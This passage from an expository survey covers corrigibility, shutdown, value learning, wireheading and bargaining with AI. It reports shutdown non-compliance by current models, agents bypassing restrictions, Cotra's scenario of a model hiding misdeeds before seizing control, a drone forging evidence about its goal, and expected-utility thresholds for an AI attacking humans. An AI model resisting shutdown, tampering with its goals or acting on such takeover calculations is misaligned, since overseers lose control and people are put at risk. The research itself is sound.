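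*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The chess robot would prefer 1,001 wins to 1,000 over a full day, but it would have no preference between either result and 100 wins in a day that ends at noon. Having no preference is different from valuing the outcomes equally. If the robot valued the short day exactly as much as each of the two long ones, it would have to value 1,000 and 1,001 wins equally, but it prefers 1,001, so its preferences can't be represented by giving each outcome a single utility number.

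Thornley proves that this pattern, together with other conditions, produces an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. Suppose a day ending at noon yields 500 wins and a full day yields 1,000, and that obstructing the button reduces the total by 5 wins in either case. A robot that gives the two lengths equal weight, however its actions change their probabilities, values leaving the button alone at 750 and obstructing it at 745. Unlike Armstrong's robot, it also plans for the button being pressed.

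In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and co-authors trained simple agents in small grid worlds, using a reward that discounts repeated choices of the same run length. The agents learned to pursue goals effectively within each run length and to choose between lengths at random. A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the work to language models. Even if the training succeeds on powerful systems, it addresses only the timing of shutdown, and an agent choosing between two runs of the same length would still prefer the one in which people get in its way less.

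Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps numerical utilities but uses five separate ones. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on other goals (the attainable utility measure from the previous section) and doing the task. The paper extends the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), where a robot can act at once, switch itself off or let a human decide. Nayebi proves that no single reward meets all five shutdown requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its reward and some catastrophes earn a high reward.

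The weights make the robot wait for approval. With invented weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and a task score between −1 and 1, acting without approval lowers the approval score from 1 to −1, a weighted loss of 20. The robot could gain at most 19 in return (12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task), so waiting scores higher. The argument holds only if the task score has a fixed maximum, which an open-ended count of chess wins doesn't have.

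The result is clean for a single decision, but its extension to many steps, with utilities that the system has learned only approximately, is much weaker than it first appears. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today, and $\alpha_4$ the weight on low impact. The theorem requires a safety margin that is smaller than $\alpha_4$ but greater than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of all the weights and is therefore greater than $4\alpha_4$. That is impossible unless $\gamma$ is below 1/9, so the theorem applies only to agents that hardly plan ahead. When $\gamma$ is 0.05, one factor in the bound on the probability of failure reaches about 168,000 after five steps.

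Nayebi's agents pass their values on to the systems they create, but only because the model defines creation that way. If an attacker rewrites those values, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi shows this by describing an agent that does something forbidden exactly when an arbitrary program finishes running, which no algorithm can always predict. It is still feasible to check whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

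Current models usually stop when told to, but not always. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models in *ShutdownMod*. When models could check that a request to stop was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and sometimes cited unfinished work after confirming the request. When they could not check, one model failed to comply in 47.5% of cases on one set of tasks, while some of the more obedient models also stopped for fake requests planted in the files they were reading.

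## Designing or learning the utility function

Penalty terms and utility indifference both modify a goal that somebody has already chosen. Omohundro's first remedy was to choose a good goal from the start. The system would still have the same drives, but they would serve that goal. A system that valued human health and well-being would still gather resources, but it would have no reason to take them from people who needed them. The remedy works only if someone can state such a goal or build a machine that learns it.

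### The genie and the constitution

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, presented at the Singularity Summit, Omohundro (2007) said that most AI research was about a system's beliefs, but that the critical issue was now the choice of utility function. He compared designers to people in genie stories, who get exactly what they ask for and find they didn't want it.

Omohundro used the American founders to illustrate the order of the work. They started with a vision of the rights they wanted citizens to enjoy, then needed a "technology" to make it real, which was the Constitution with its balance of powers. In his talk of 19 March 2008, he said the Bill of Rights expressed the vision, and devices such as the separation of powers put it into practice. His own list of what to protect included love, joy, art, animals and family. He didn't derive the list from a theory, but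 said, "These things matter because they matter to us."

Omohundro thought the choice would require much discussion, including with people who were not technologists. An exchange he saw at the Memphis conference probably strengthened that view. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis asked the audience who would go full speed ahead with artificial general intelligence even if it were likely to cause human extinction, and by Omohundro's account, half of them raised their hands.

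He took Bhutan as a role model for choosing values, which measures Gross National Happiness instead of gross national product and so makes its values explicit. But telling a machine to maximise such an index is risky, because changing the figure might be easier than making anyone happy.

### Winning games and counting wins

Omohundro recognized this problem in his example of a chess robot, which needs an internal register to count its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can stop playing and just increase the number. This is usually called wireheading, after an experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves and ignored food. In Memphis, Omohundro said that the problem disappears if designers define the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. A robot whose goal is to win games gains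 nothing by changing the register, which only records its wins.

Later that month, Omohundro explained that such a robot would also have a reason to protect its register from "counterfeit utility". His example of a system without this protection was Eurisko, an early program that could alter its own rules. Eurisko favoured rules that had suggested other useful rules. One rule became favoured by going through the system and adding itself to the list of rules credited with suggesting anything good.

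The remedy also requires the system to keep the utility function it was given. Omohundro expected most systems to protect their utility functions, but he and his colleagues found exceptions. A machine short of memory might delete the part of its utility function that deals with an invasion from Mars, which would be a mistake if the invasion happened. Another might add a desire for revenge, so that a thief who could inspect its utility function would believe its threats.

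Omohundro's 2008 answer does not explain how a machine that receives only sensor data can have a goal about the world. His 2012 formula assigns utilities to sequences of sensations, and a robot that controls its sensors could fake those too.

### Why the goal is hard to write down

In 2012, Omohundro considered the utilitarian aim of maximising the sum of everyone's utilities as a candidate for a complete goal, but thought it too simple. He pointed to Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", which is that a large enough population of people who barely survive has a higher total utility than a smaller population of very happy people. With invented numbers, ten billion people at 90 units each make 900 billion, while a trillion people at 1 unit each make 1,000 billion. A machine maximising the total would try to create the second world if it had the power. Omohundro planned to leave such questions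 to later stages of the scaffolding strategy.

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on several theorems in ethics which appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can satisfy all of people's strong moral intuitions. Eckersley concludes that a general AI should not have a utility function.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, published in the same book as Omohundro's 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) make a longer case against writing values down. They imagine an enormously powerful "Golem Genie" that takes every instruction literally. It will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles people give it, throughout the universe and for ever. If people tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If they tell it to minimise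 human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If they ask it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than giving billions of people what they want now.

Drawing on a 2011 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser and Helm argued that the genie lacks common sense. On this view, common sense is a set of complex psychological adaptations that humans have and a designed mind may not. People rarely notice how much an instruction leaves out because they rely on common sense to fill it in.

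Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that people know their own values well enough to list them. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Few noticed, and those who didn't gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Other studies in the survey suggest that the smell of fresh bread, or a bad smell too faint to notice, can sway moral judgments. (Psychologists have had trouble repeating some results of this kind, but the case for complex values doesn't depend on them.)

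### Dewey's value learners

If people can't write down a machine's goal, the machine might learn it. The standard method, reinforcement learning, trains a system to collect a numerical reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that a capable system would pursue the reward itself, regardless of what its designers intended. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with an owner who says "friendly" when an AI behaves well. A reinforcement learner tries to make the owner say the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as a clue to what the owner wants, and may act without expecting praise if the values it has learned support the action.

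Dewey's agent considers many candidate utility functions and weights each by its probability. Let $h$ be a complete course of actions and sensations up to the agent's horizon, and $h_{<t}$ the part that has already happened. The agent chooses

$$A_t=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<t},a)\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to the course $h$, and $P_2$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything that happens in $h$. The agent therefore judges each possible future by what it would know about values at the end of that future.

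The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains why this matters with a drone delivering a sandwich to an owner who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely. The first candidate utility function gives 10 points for delivery to the home, and the second gives 6 for delivery to the office, where the sandwich arrives cold. Each gives nothing for the wrong address. The drone loses one point for phoning the owner and one for forging a message that says "I'm at home". The first column below is for a drone that keeps weighting the two functions equally whatever it learns. The second is for a value learner that knows a forged message proves nothing, and the third is for one that believes any message, including its own forgeries. The best action in each column is in bold.

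| Action | Fixed weights | Sound rule for evidence | Believes any message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fly to the home without asking | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| Phone, then fly to the address given | 3 | **7** | 7 |
| Forge the message, then fly to the home | 4 | 4 | **9** |

The first drone expects no benefit from phoning, because its fixed weights always make the home the better guess. The second phones because it expects to learn the right goal and then score 10 or 6, depending on the goal, minus a penalty for the call. The third gives itself the easier goal.

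According to the post, Dewey noted that an agent can't deliberately make a candidate more probable if its probabilities are well-behaved. In symbols, the requirement is that for every action $a$ and every candidate $U$,

$$\sum_h P_1(h\mid h_{<t},a)\,P_2(U\mid h)=P_2(U\mid h_{<t})$$

A phone call moves the weight on "home" to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average stays at one half. A forgery always moves it to 1, which breaks the rule. But the rule doesn't exclude all tampering. The third drone could toss a coin to choose which message to forge. The average weight would stay at one half, and the drone's expected score would be 7 points, the same as from an honest call, but it would have learned nothing about its owner.

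The agent's structure has also changed less than it appears from the formula. The inner sum depends only on $h$, so it is itself a utility function, $U^*(h)=\sum_U P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$. According to the post, changing goals in response to history just produces another goal defined on history. Omohundro's argument therefore applies in full to a value learner, which has a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop anyone from correcting $P_2$. These drives help it learn and serve people's values if the designers chose a good rule for evidence, but if the rule is bad, the agent will resist attempts to fix it.

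The design also works badly when its calculations are simplified. No real system can examine every possible future, but an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead will want its later selves to keep considering the same stretch of time instead of looking further ahead. A commenter on the post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years the hedonist will start worrying about the debt, so the best plan now includes a way to prevent the worry.

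### Hibbard's goals about a modelled world

Omohundro had left open the problem of how a goal can be about the world rather than the sensors, and Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took it up. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that a reinforcement learner would use it. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the box can show a constant 1. If the agent averages 0.9 without the box, using it becomes the better choice once the agent assigns a probability of about 91% to the box's existence, and exploration can raise that probability.

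Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggested that people avoid the box because they care about things they can't currently see. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he would have avoided any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. His agent first finds the most probable model $q$ of its surroundings, given its history and a preference for short programs. It then calculates utility from the internal states of that model:

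$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is a course of internal states that would explain the history $h$, and $u_q$ scores the two together.

In one of his examples, an agent can observe a switch that is set at random every four steps, and it scores a point whenever its last action matches the switch's position. If the agent observes the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent keeps observing the switch because its score depends on the actual position, which false observations don't change.

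Hibbard also proved that such an agent will not change its utility function, provided that its environment can't read or alter its program and that it makes a change only when it strictly gains by doing so. His result on delusion is weaker because it rests on two examples. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model has no need to keep observing, and so no reason to keep its observations accurate. The designers must also describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will look like. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent finds something in its model that matches John Smith and his health.

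A later paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), found that giving an agent goals about states of the world does not guarantee that it will avoid wireheading. A faulty sensor or a rigged counter is part of the world, so a utility function can give its highest score to a state in which the agent has deceived itself. Hibbard replied privately that his functions were different in spirit. The finding still qualifies Omohundro's 2008 advice, because a goal about the world is safe from wireheading only if it concerns the right part of the world.

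### The two-stage agent

In his second paper of 2012, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard accepted that people can't write down human values accurately. He drew an analogy with machine translation, in which programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than rules written by linguists. But learning values this way takes a powerful AI, which would be unsafe unless it already knew them. Hibbard therefore proposed separating the learning from the acting.

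The first agent only learns. It records what happens while many separate, human-level AI systems talk to people on its behalf. After a period set by the designers, it reports the model that best explains the record, including a model of each person. Hibbard proved that it will report accurately and do nothing else. It fits its model to past events, so the report can't improve the fit, and it doesn't predict the report's effects.

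The second agent acts in the world, and it uses the modelled people to judge possible futures. It places a model of each person, as that person was at the start, in a simulation of the future and asks for a score between 0 and 1. If $D$ is the list of people and $u_d$ the score from person $d$, the utility of that future is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}f(u_d)$$

The function $f$ rises more steeply at low scores, to favour people who are badly off. If $f$ is the square root, raising a person's score from 0.16 to 0.36 adds 0.2 to the sum, while raising it from 0.64 to 0.84 adds about 0.12.

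The following table shows what each part of the design is for.

| Part of the design | Behaviour it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Utility calculated from a model of the world | Faking its own observations |
| A first agent that only reports a model | Harming people before it knows their values |
| Values learned from people, not from a written list | Harm caused by mistakes in the list, such as taking resources people need |
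| Scores from people as they were at the start | Changing people's values to make them easier to satisfy |
| A fixed list of people | Creating new people who are easy to satisfy |

Suppose the second agent can either improve hospitals or operate on people so that they want only to lie on the ground. People would score the future with better hospitals at 0.7 both before and after the change. They would score the other future at 0.05 before the operation and 1 after it. An agent that relied on the later scores would operate, but Hibbard's would improve the hospitals. The fixed list also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people does not raise the average.

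The proof about the first agent holds, but it covers the easier part of the problem. Hibbard assumes that the human-level systems talking to people are safe, and building those systems is a large part of the problem. He finds the best model by searching every program up to a certain length, which no computer could do for a record of human life. He acknowledges that the definitions still need a practical implementation.

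Hibbard did not prove that the second agent avoids every unintended behaviour, but he argued that it would never cause human extinction, since every sane person would give that future almost the lowest possible score. This argument depends on the simulation showing people what matters. As Hibbard conceded, they explore a possible future briefly instead of living in it. An agent searching for high scores may therefore choose futures that seem good on a short visit.

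The fixed list is also a problem because people's values change and new people are born. Hibbard thought the agent should probably relearn values and update the list from time to time. But *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a forum post, argues that an AI that serves whoever exists at the time will foresee that its goal will change, and that preventing the change would serve its current goal better.

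Hibbard replied that the updates are part of the agent's definition, not actions it chooses. This helps only while the agent cannot interfere with them. In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) treated this conflict between an agent's definition and its utility function as a problem of its own, and proposed agents that model themselves to avoid it. He also called his design "collectivist and intrusive", which didn't suit his own politics, but he feared that competing AI systems would be more dangerous.

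### Evidence, tampering and inconsistent people

Dewey's designers don't have to list human values, but they do have to specify, through $P_2$, how every possible course of events counts as evidence about those values. If $P_2$ treats purchases as evidence, an addict's spending will indicate that he values drugs. If it treats what people say about themselves as evidence, it will count the explanations of the men who said why they preferred a photograph they hadn't chosen. Muehlhauser and Helm were wary of learning from examples. They repeated a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day.

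An agent may also cause these errors deliberately, by tampering with the learning process. In a 2015 paper, Armstrong pointed out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns, and these may give it a reason to steer the process. He showed that the problem is fully solvable for agents that work with probabilities over utility functions, but noted that this may be too restrictive for general agents. Evidence from living people is especially vulnerable to tampering. The sandwich-drone post suggests imagining an AI with a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button has positive expected utility for the AI, the design is flawed, even if the AI's only task is to pick out handwritten nines. The post proposes having the AI predict changes to its goal with a model that leaves out its influence on people, which it describes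 as a strange kind of doublethink.

Even honest evidence about a person's preferences can conflict. No utility function fits circular preferences like those of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, so a value learner has to treat at least one of the preferences as a mistake. The formula doesn't specify which. Muehlhauser and Helm saw some hope in neuroscience, because the brain seems to have several systems for valuing things, and one that plans ahead may be more consistent than the habits that compete with it.

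Muehlhauser and Helm preferred to base the utility function on the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. Extrapolating values could remove some contradictions among them and leave room for moral progress, but Muehlhauser and Helm listed basic open questions, including whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and whether the values would converge.

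Learned goals are now routine, though in a simpler form than Dewey or Hibbard had in mind. Developers of language models commonly collect judgments about which of two answers is better, fit a scoring program to them, and train the model to score well. Some also train on written principles, and Anthropic calls its set a constitution. The scoring program estimates what people want, but it acts as a reward during training, so a model can learn to score well without doing what they want, much as Dewey feared. These models don't choose actions by averaging over an explicit list of candidate utility functions, and designers can't inspect a model to find out what goal, if any, it has acquired. The agents that bypassed restrictions and made unauthorised changes in the 2026 studies came from developers who use this kind of training.

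## Making cooperation the better choice

A chess robot that cares only about chess has no objection to attacking its owners, but it will attack only if it expects to win more games that way than by cooperating with them. People can influence that comparison without teaching the robot their values, for instance by rewarding cooperation or making an attack likely to fail.

### When an attack pays

Carl Shulman, a sympathetic critic who had found the flaw in Omohundro's self-terminating chess machine, replied to the drives argument in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed, and it also has less reason to try, because it might do better by cooperating than by risking defeat.

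The condition for an attack takes one line to derive. Let $p$ be the AI's chance of winning a conflict, and let $W$, $L$ and $C$ be the utilities it assigns to winning, losing and cooperating. An attack has the higher expected utility if

$$pW+(1-p)L>C,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{C-L}{W-L}$$

In an invented example, people let two chess robots win 990 games each in return for good behaviour. A robot that took over the world could win a million. The first robot values every win equally, while the second values only its first 1,000.

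| | Values every win | Values only the first 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Utility of cooperating, $C$ | 990 | 990 |
| Utility of winning a conflict, $W$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Utility of losing, $L$ | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks if its chance of winning exceeds | 0.1% | 99% |

The insatiable robot attacks even if it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, while the satiable one attacks only if it is nearly certain to win. Shulman suggested that if robustly safe AI can't be built, people could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. He also suggested making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a threatening system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

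The two suggestions work best together. If each robot has a 30% chance of winning, people can keep the satiable one peaceful by offering it slightly more than 300 games. The insatiable one requires more than 300,000, nearly a third of the total. A robot with diminishing returns falls in between. If its utility is the square root of its wins, slightly more than 90,000 is enough.

How people treat a defeated system also affects the threshold. If they let the satiable robot keep 900 wins after a failed attack, the threshold drops from 99% to 90%, because losing deters it less. Threats can do little to raise the threshold, because a robot that counts only wins can't end up with fewer than zero.

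A satiable goal doesn't remove the drives, however. The robot in the table is still ten games short, and it would take over the world to get them if success were certain. Cooperation also depends on the robot believing the offer. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their word, and that it gets nothing if they don't, cooperating is worth 495 and the threshold falls to 49.5%.

An offer also has to remain attractive over time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold for confronting humans that depends on the chance of a shutdown and on the AI's discount factor, the weight it gives to later rewards. As a simplified example, suppose the robot wins the same number of games every day, but each day there is a 1% chance that people shut it down for good. Confronting them would end that risk if it succeeded and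 end the robot's play if it failed. If a win tomorrow counts for 90% of a win today, confrontation is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 92%. If tomorrow's win counts for 99.9%, a 9% chance is enough. Payment alone may therefore not satisfy a patient system, because it most needs an assurance against shutdown, which people have good reasons not to give. Armstrong's compensation could help by removing the loss from a shutdown.

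### Making deals with AI systems

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the same reasoning to language models. Training can leave a model with preferences that nobody intended, and some of them take very little to satisfy. The main example is a model that wants high scores from its training process. Developers could give it the top score and apply the resulting update to a copy that they never deploy. This works only if the model doesn't care which copy gets the update.

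To find the right reward, developers would offer the model a choice during a real task between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever it most wants that is easy to provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the model was roughly indifferent between the two. During deployment, the model would receive this reward for every task unless developers caught it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. In theory, a model that wants only things that are easy to provide would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 99% of its confidence that developers will keep providing the reward. If that confidence is 90%, the threshold is about 89%.

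The essay compares such preferences to hunger. A hungry dog may obey its trainer more readily, but only while obedience is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog and a bag of food has spilled nearby, hunger makes the dog less obedient. Developers are in a similar position when they ask a model for safety research they can't check.

Developers who instead punish the misbehaviour they catch may make things worse. In a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which the essay discusses, developers train a model called Alex against each misdeed they detect. Alex hides its misdeeds more carefully until it is confident enough to seize control. Giving Alex the rewards it wants would remove much of its motive to do so, if it has no larger ambitions.

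That condition is the hardest to check. The essay considers a model whose preferences are 90% cheap to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the cheap ones are satisfied, the ambitious ones drive its behavior, although the model could still lose its payments if developers catch it acting on them. A model might also overestimate its chance of success, or work less hard once paid. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to work on AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

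Finding out what a model wants is another obstacle. The essay's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of something cheap that it wanted more. Claude generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose the donation in one run and rejected the choice in the other. Two runs reveal very little, especially since one was set up so that the donation could never be worse than the gamble. The author still paid the money, because models will have no reason to believe later offers if developers break their word in experiments.

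In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks why deals might fail even when both sides would gain from them. He uses a bargaining model that political scientists developed to explain wars. Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for 100 units of resources, the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The AI expects 20 units from war and humanity expects 60, so any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40 is better for both. But if the AI puts its own chance at 60%, it will demand at least 50, which is more than the 40 humanity would accept. Goldstein thinks such failures of information are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and humans analyse information differently.

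He also expects commitment problems. If the AI's chance of winning will be 80% next year, people may doubt that it will still accept 30 units then, so they have a reason to fight while they are ahead. Conversely, an AI that expects to lose bargaining power has a reason to act early. Each side needs a way to bind itself. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing legal institutions are unprepared for this kind of competition. Some proposals would give AI systems legal rights and liabilities so that they could pursue their goals by trading. Paying models to satisfy their cheap preferences is a much smaller change, and it doesn't give an ambitious AI the right to outcompete people in the economy.

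### Cooperation as the highest goal

Shulman's approach relies on people making a good offer. Mark Waser, of the Digital Wisdom Institute, thought a far-sighted AI would choose to cooperate even without one. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), he accepted that effective intelligences should have the drives Omohundro described, but rejected the conclusion that they are likely to behave like sociopaths. He had first made this reply in 2008, using humans as his counterexample. He argued that an intelligence with enough foresight will realise that ignoring other people's interests works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

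Suppose the chess robot wins 30 games a month by trading honestly with a town. If it cheats the town, it wins 50 games in the first month, but then the town refuses to deal with it and it wins only 10 a month on its own. Over a year, honest trade brings 360 wins and cheating brings 160. The robot can prefer honest trade without caring about the town, and the same argument applies if its goal involves draughts or parcels instead of chess. In this sense, cooperation is as general a tendency as Omohundro's drives. Morgan Waser, in *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, describes it as a "drive for community" that Omohundro's account leaves out.

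Mark Waser didn't want to rely on every system working this out in time. He conceded that a poorly designed AI could "easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser 2010), he had already proposed giving machines an unchangeable highest goal that is best for everyone, including the machines. Low-level sensations, emotions and biases would support the goal and keep behaviour reasonably correct even if the machine was immature, faulty or under attack by saboteurs.

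By 2014, Waser had taken the content of the goal from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defines morality by its function of suppressing or regulating selfishness and making cooperative social life possible. To turn this into a utility function, Waser proposed scoring an action by its effect on goals that nearly everyone shares, such as survival, self-improvement, efficient use of resources, community and reproduction. The list closely resembles Omohundro's drives, but here the goals are those of other individuals. A robbery scores badly because it sets back the victims' goals, whether the robot robs them at a cash machine, takes their phones or hires somebody to do it.

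This avoids having to list every kind of theft, but the designers still have to decide how to weigh different goals and whose goals count. Waser wanted no distinction between human and artificial minds. He thought that putting human needs first, as Yudkowsky proposed, was selfish and would make people less safe in the long run. But if every mind counts equally, a robot that can make a million copies of itself might outweigh a town. Waser hoped to add measures of diversity and justice later.

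Waser didn't trust calculation to keep a machine moral, because people often use reasoning to excuse what they want to do. In his view, consequences are what ultimately matter, but nobody can predict them reliably, so fixed rules are often needed instead. Guilt and shame help people follow such rules, and people can't simply switch these emotions off. He wanted machines to have well-designed emotions that they could not modify and that could overrule their reasoning.

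His cautionary example was Eurisko, the program in which one rule gave itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Another rule declared that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. That rule happened to be among the first Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, eventually protected a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the program. That was enough for a program of the early 1980s, but a more capable system that expected to win more games if it felt no guilt would have the motive Omohundro had described for getting around the barrier. The emotions Waser proposed are therefore safe only if something else limits self-modification.

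### When one side is far stronger

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways greater intelligence might make an AI treat people better. The AI might find kindness useful, have acquired a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately designed for them.

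Waser's argument from foresight treats kindness as useful to the agent. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Joshua Fox explained that this sort of benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, and that humans may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. In the example of the town, the robot behaves well because it wins only 10 games a month without the town's help. Suppose it could do the townspeople's work itself and win 40 a month alone. Cheating would then bring 490 wins over the year, while honest trade would still bring 360. More foresight wouldn't make honest trade the better choice, because the gap grows with each extra month the robot considers.

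Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, raise the same objection to "tit-for-tat", in which each player cooperates until the other cheats and then retaliates. Tit-for-tat works well between players with similar power and similar options, but they point out that even then, a better strategy is to appear cooperative and cheat whenever nobody will notice. They also argue that the human example counts against Waser's position. Psychological studies suggest that people who feel powerful value others less, pay less attention to social norms and feel less compassion for people who are suffering. Human emotions may keep the peace partly because few people can escape the consequences of ignoring them.

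Waser knew of Fox and Shulman's objection and replied that threats are not essential. He argued that many diverse minds do better than a single enormous one, so sociability will always win "eventually", whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. This may be true, but the minds don't have to be human. A group of powerful AIs could get all the benefits of diversity from one another and still exploit people together. Another of Waser's proposed rules, that no machine should want to be without peers, has the same problem. He thought the harm from individuals of unmatched power outweighs the benefits, and he compared them to today's largest corporations. The rule would stop one machine from dominating the others, but two equally powerful machines are each other's peers even if both are far stronger than humanity.

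Trade has a similar limit. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry more about whether AIs obey the law and respect property than about whether AIs share their values. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the case by noting that younger people could band together and take retired people's wealth but don't, and that AIs might similarly let humanity retire. Economists also point out that a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well.

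But gains from trade don't guarantee the weaker party a living. Britain had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer covered their feed. A much stronger AI might also replace people with better trading partners, or persuade them to make ruinous deals while technically respecting their property rights. Hanson's approach therefore needs someone strong enough to enforce the law against the AIs.

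### Seven kinds of harmful system

Self-Aware Systems (2009) records a talk Omohundro gave that January on "co-opetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition, in economics, biology and AI. By 2013, he wanted a social contract enforced by AI systems powerful enough to stop any other system that broke it. In a post that February, he sorted harmful systems into seven categories, roughly from bad to worse. His definitions use "free energy" to mean energy available to do work.

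| Category | Why it is harmful |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its designers tried to make it safe but made mistakes |
| Simplistic | Its designers intended no harm, but its goal has harmful side effects |
| Greedy | Its goal is to control as much matter and free energy as it can |
| Destructive | Its goal is to use up free energy as fast as it can |
| Murderous | Its goal is to destroy other systems |
| Sadistic | Its goal is to frustrate the goals of other systems |
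| Sadoprolific | Its goal is to create as many other systems as it can and frustrate their goals |

The chess robot is the simplistic kind of harmful system, but a small change to its utility function would turn it into one of the worse kinds. Omohundro therefore expected the danger to spread once designs for powerful systems became widely available. He compared the problem to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out early and very hard to contain later. People can prevent a harmful system from being built, detect and stop it soon after its release, or stop it after it has gained significant resources.

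Omohundro argued that systems normally protect their goals, but he expected some to negotiate changes when the alternative is worse. A poor system might take money to promote a company's products, a defeated one might give up part of its goals to save the rest, and a criminal one might accept a law-abiding term in its utility function to avoid prison. Such deals make self-preservation a reason to cooperate, but only if the system believes that refusing would leave it worse off.

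Systems in the worst categories are harder to bargain with because their goals include nothing that other people would be glad to give. Nick Bostrom suggested to Omohundro that a deal might still be possible with a destructive system that is unsure of surviving. The other side could offer it a better chance of destroying some things in exchange for a protected zone. A new system would then replace both systems and pursue destruction outside the zone and the other side's goals inside it.

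Suppose each side has an even chance of winning everything in a war, and each values a guaranteed half at 80% of the whole. Each side then values the war at 50% and the deal at 80%, so both accept the deal. But if the destructive system values destruction in proportion to the amount, a guaranteed half is worth no more to it than the war. The war would also use up free energy, which the destructive system counts as a gain. A sadistic system would be even harder to satisfy, because it would count the other side's safety in the protected zone as a loss.

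Omohundro warned that the exchange would be very dangerous for both sides while it was under way, with many opportunities for deception. He suggested using mathematical proof to assure each side that the new system would keep the agreement.

### How strong the enforcers must be

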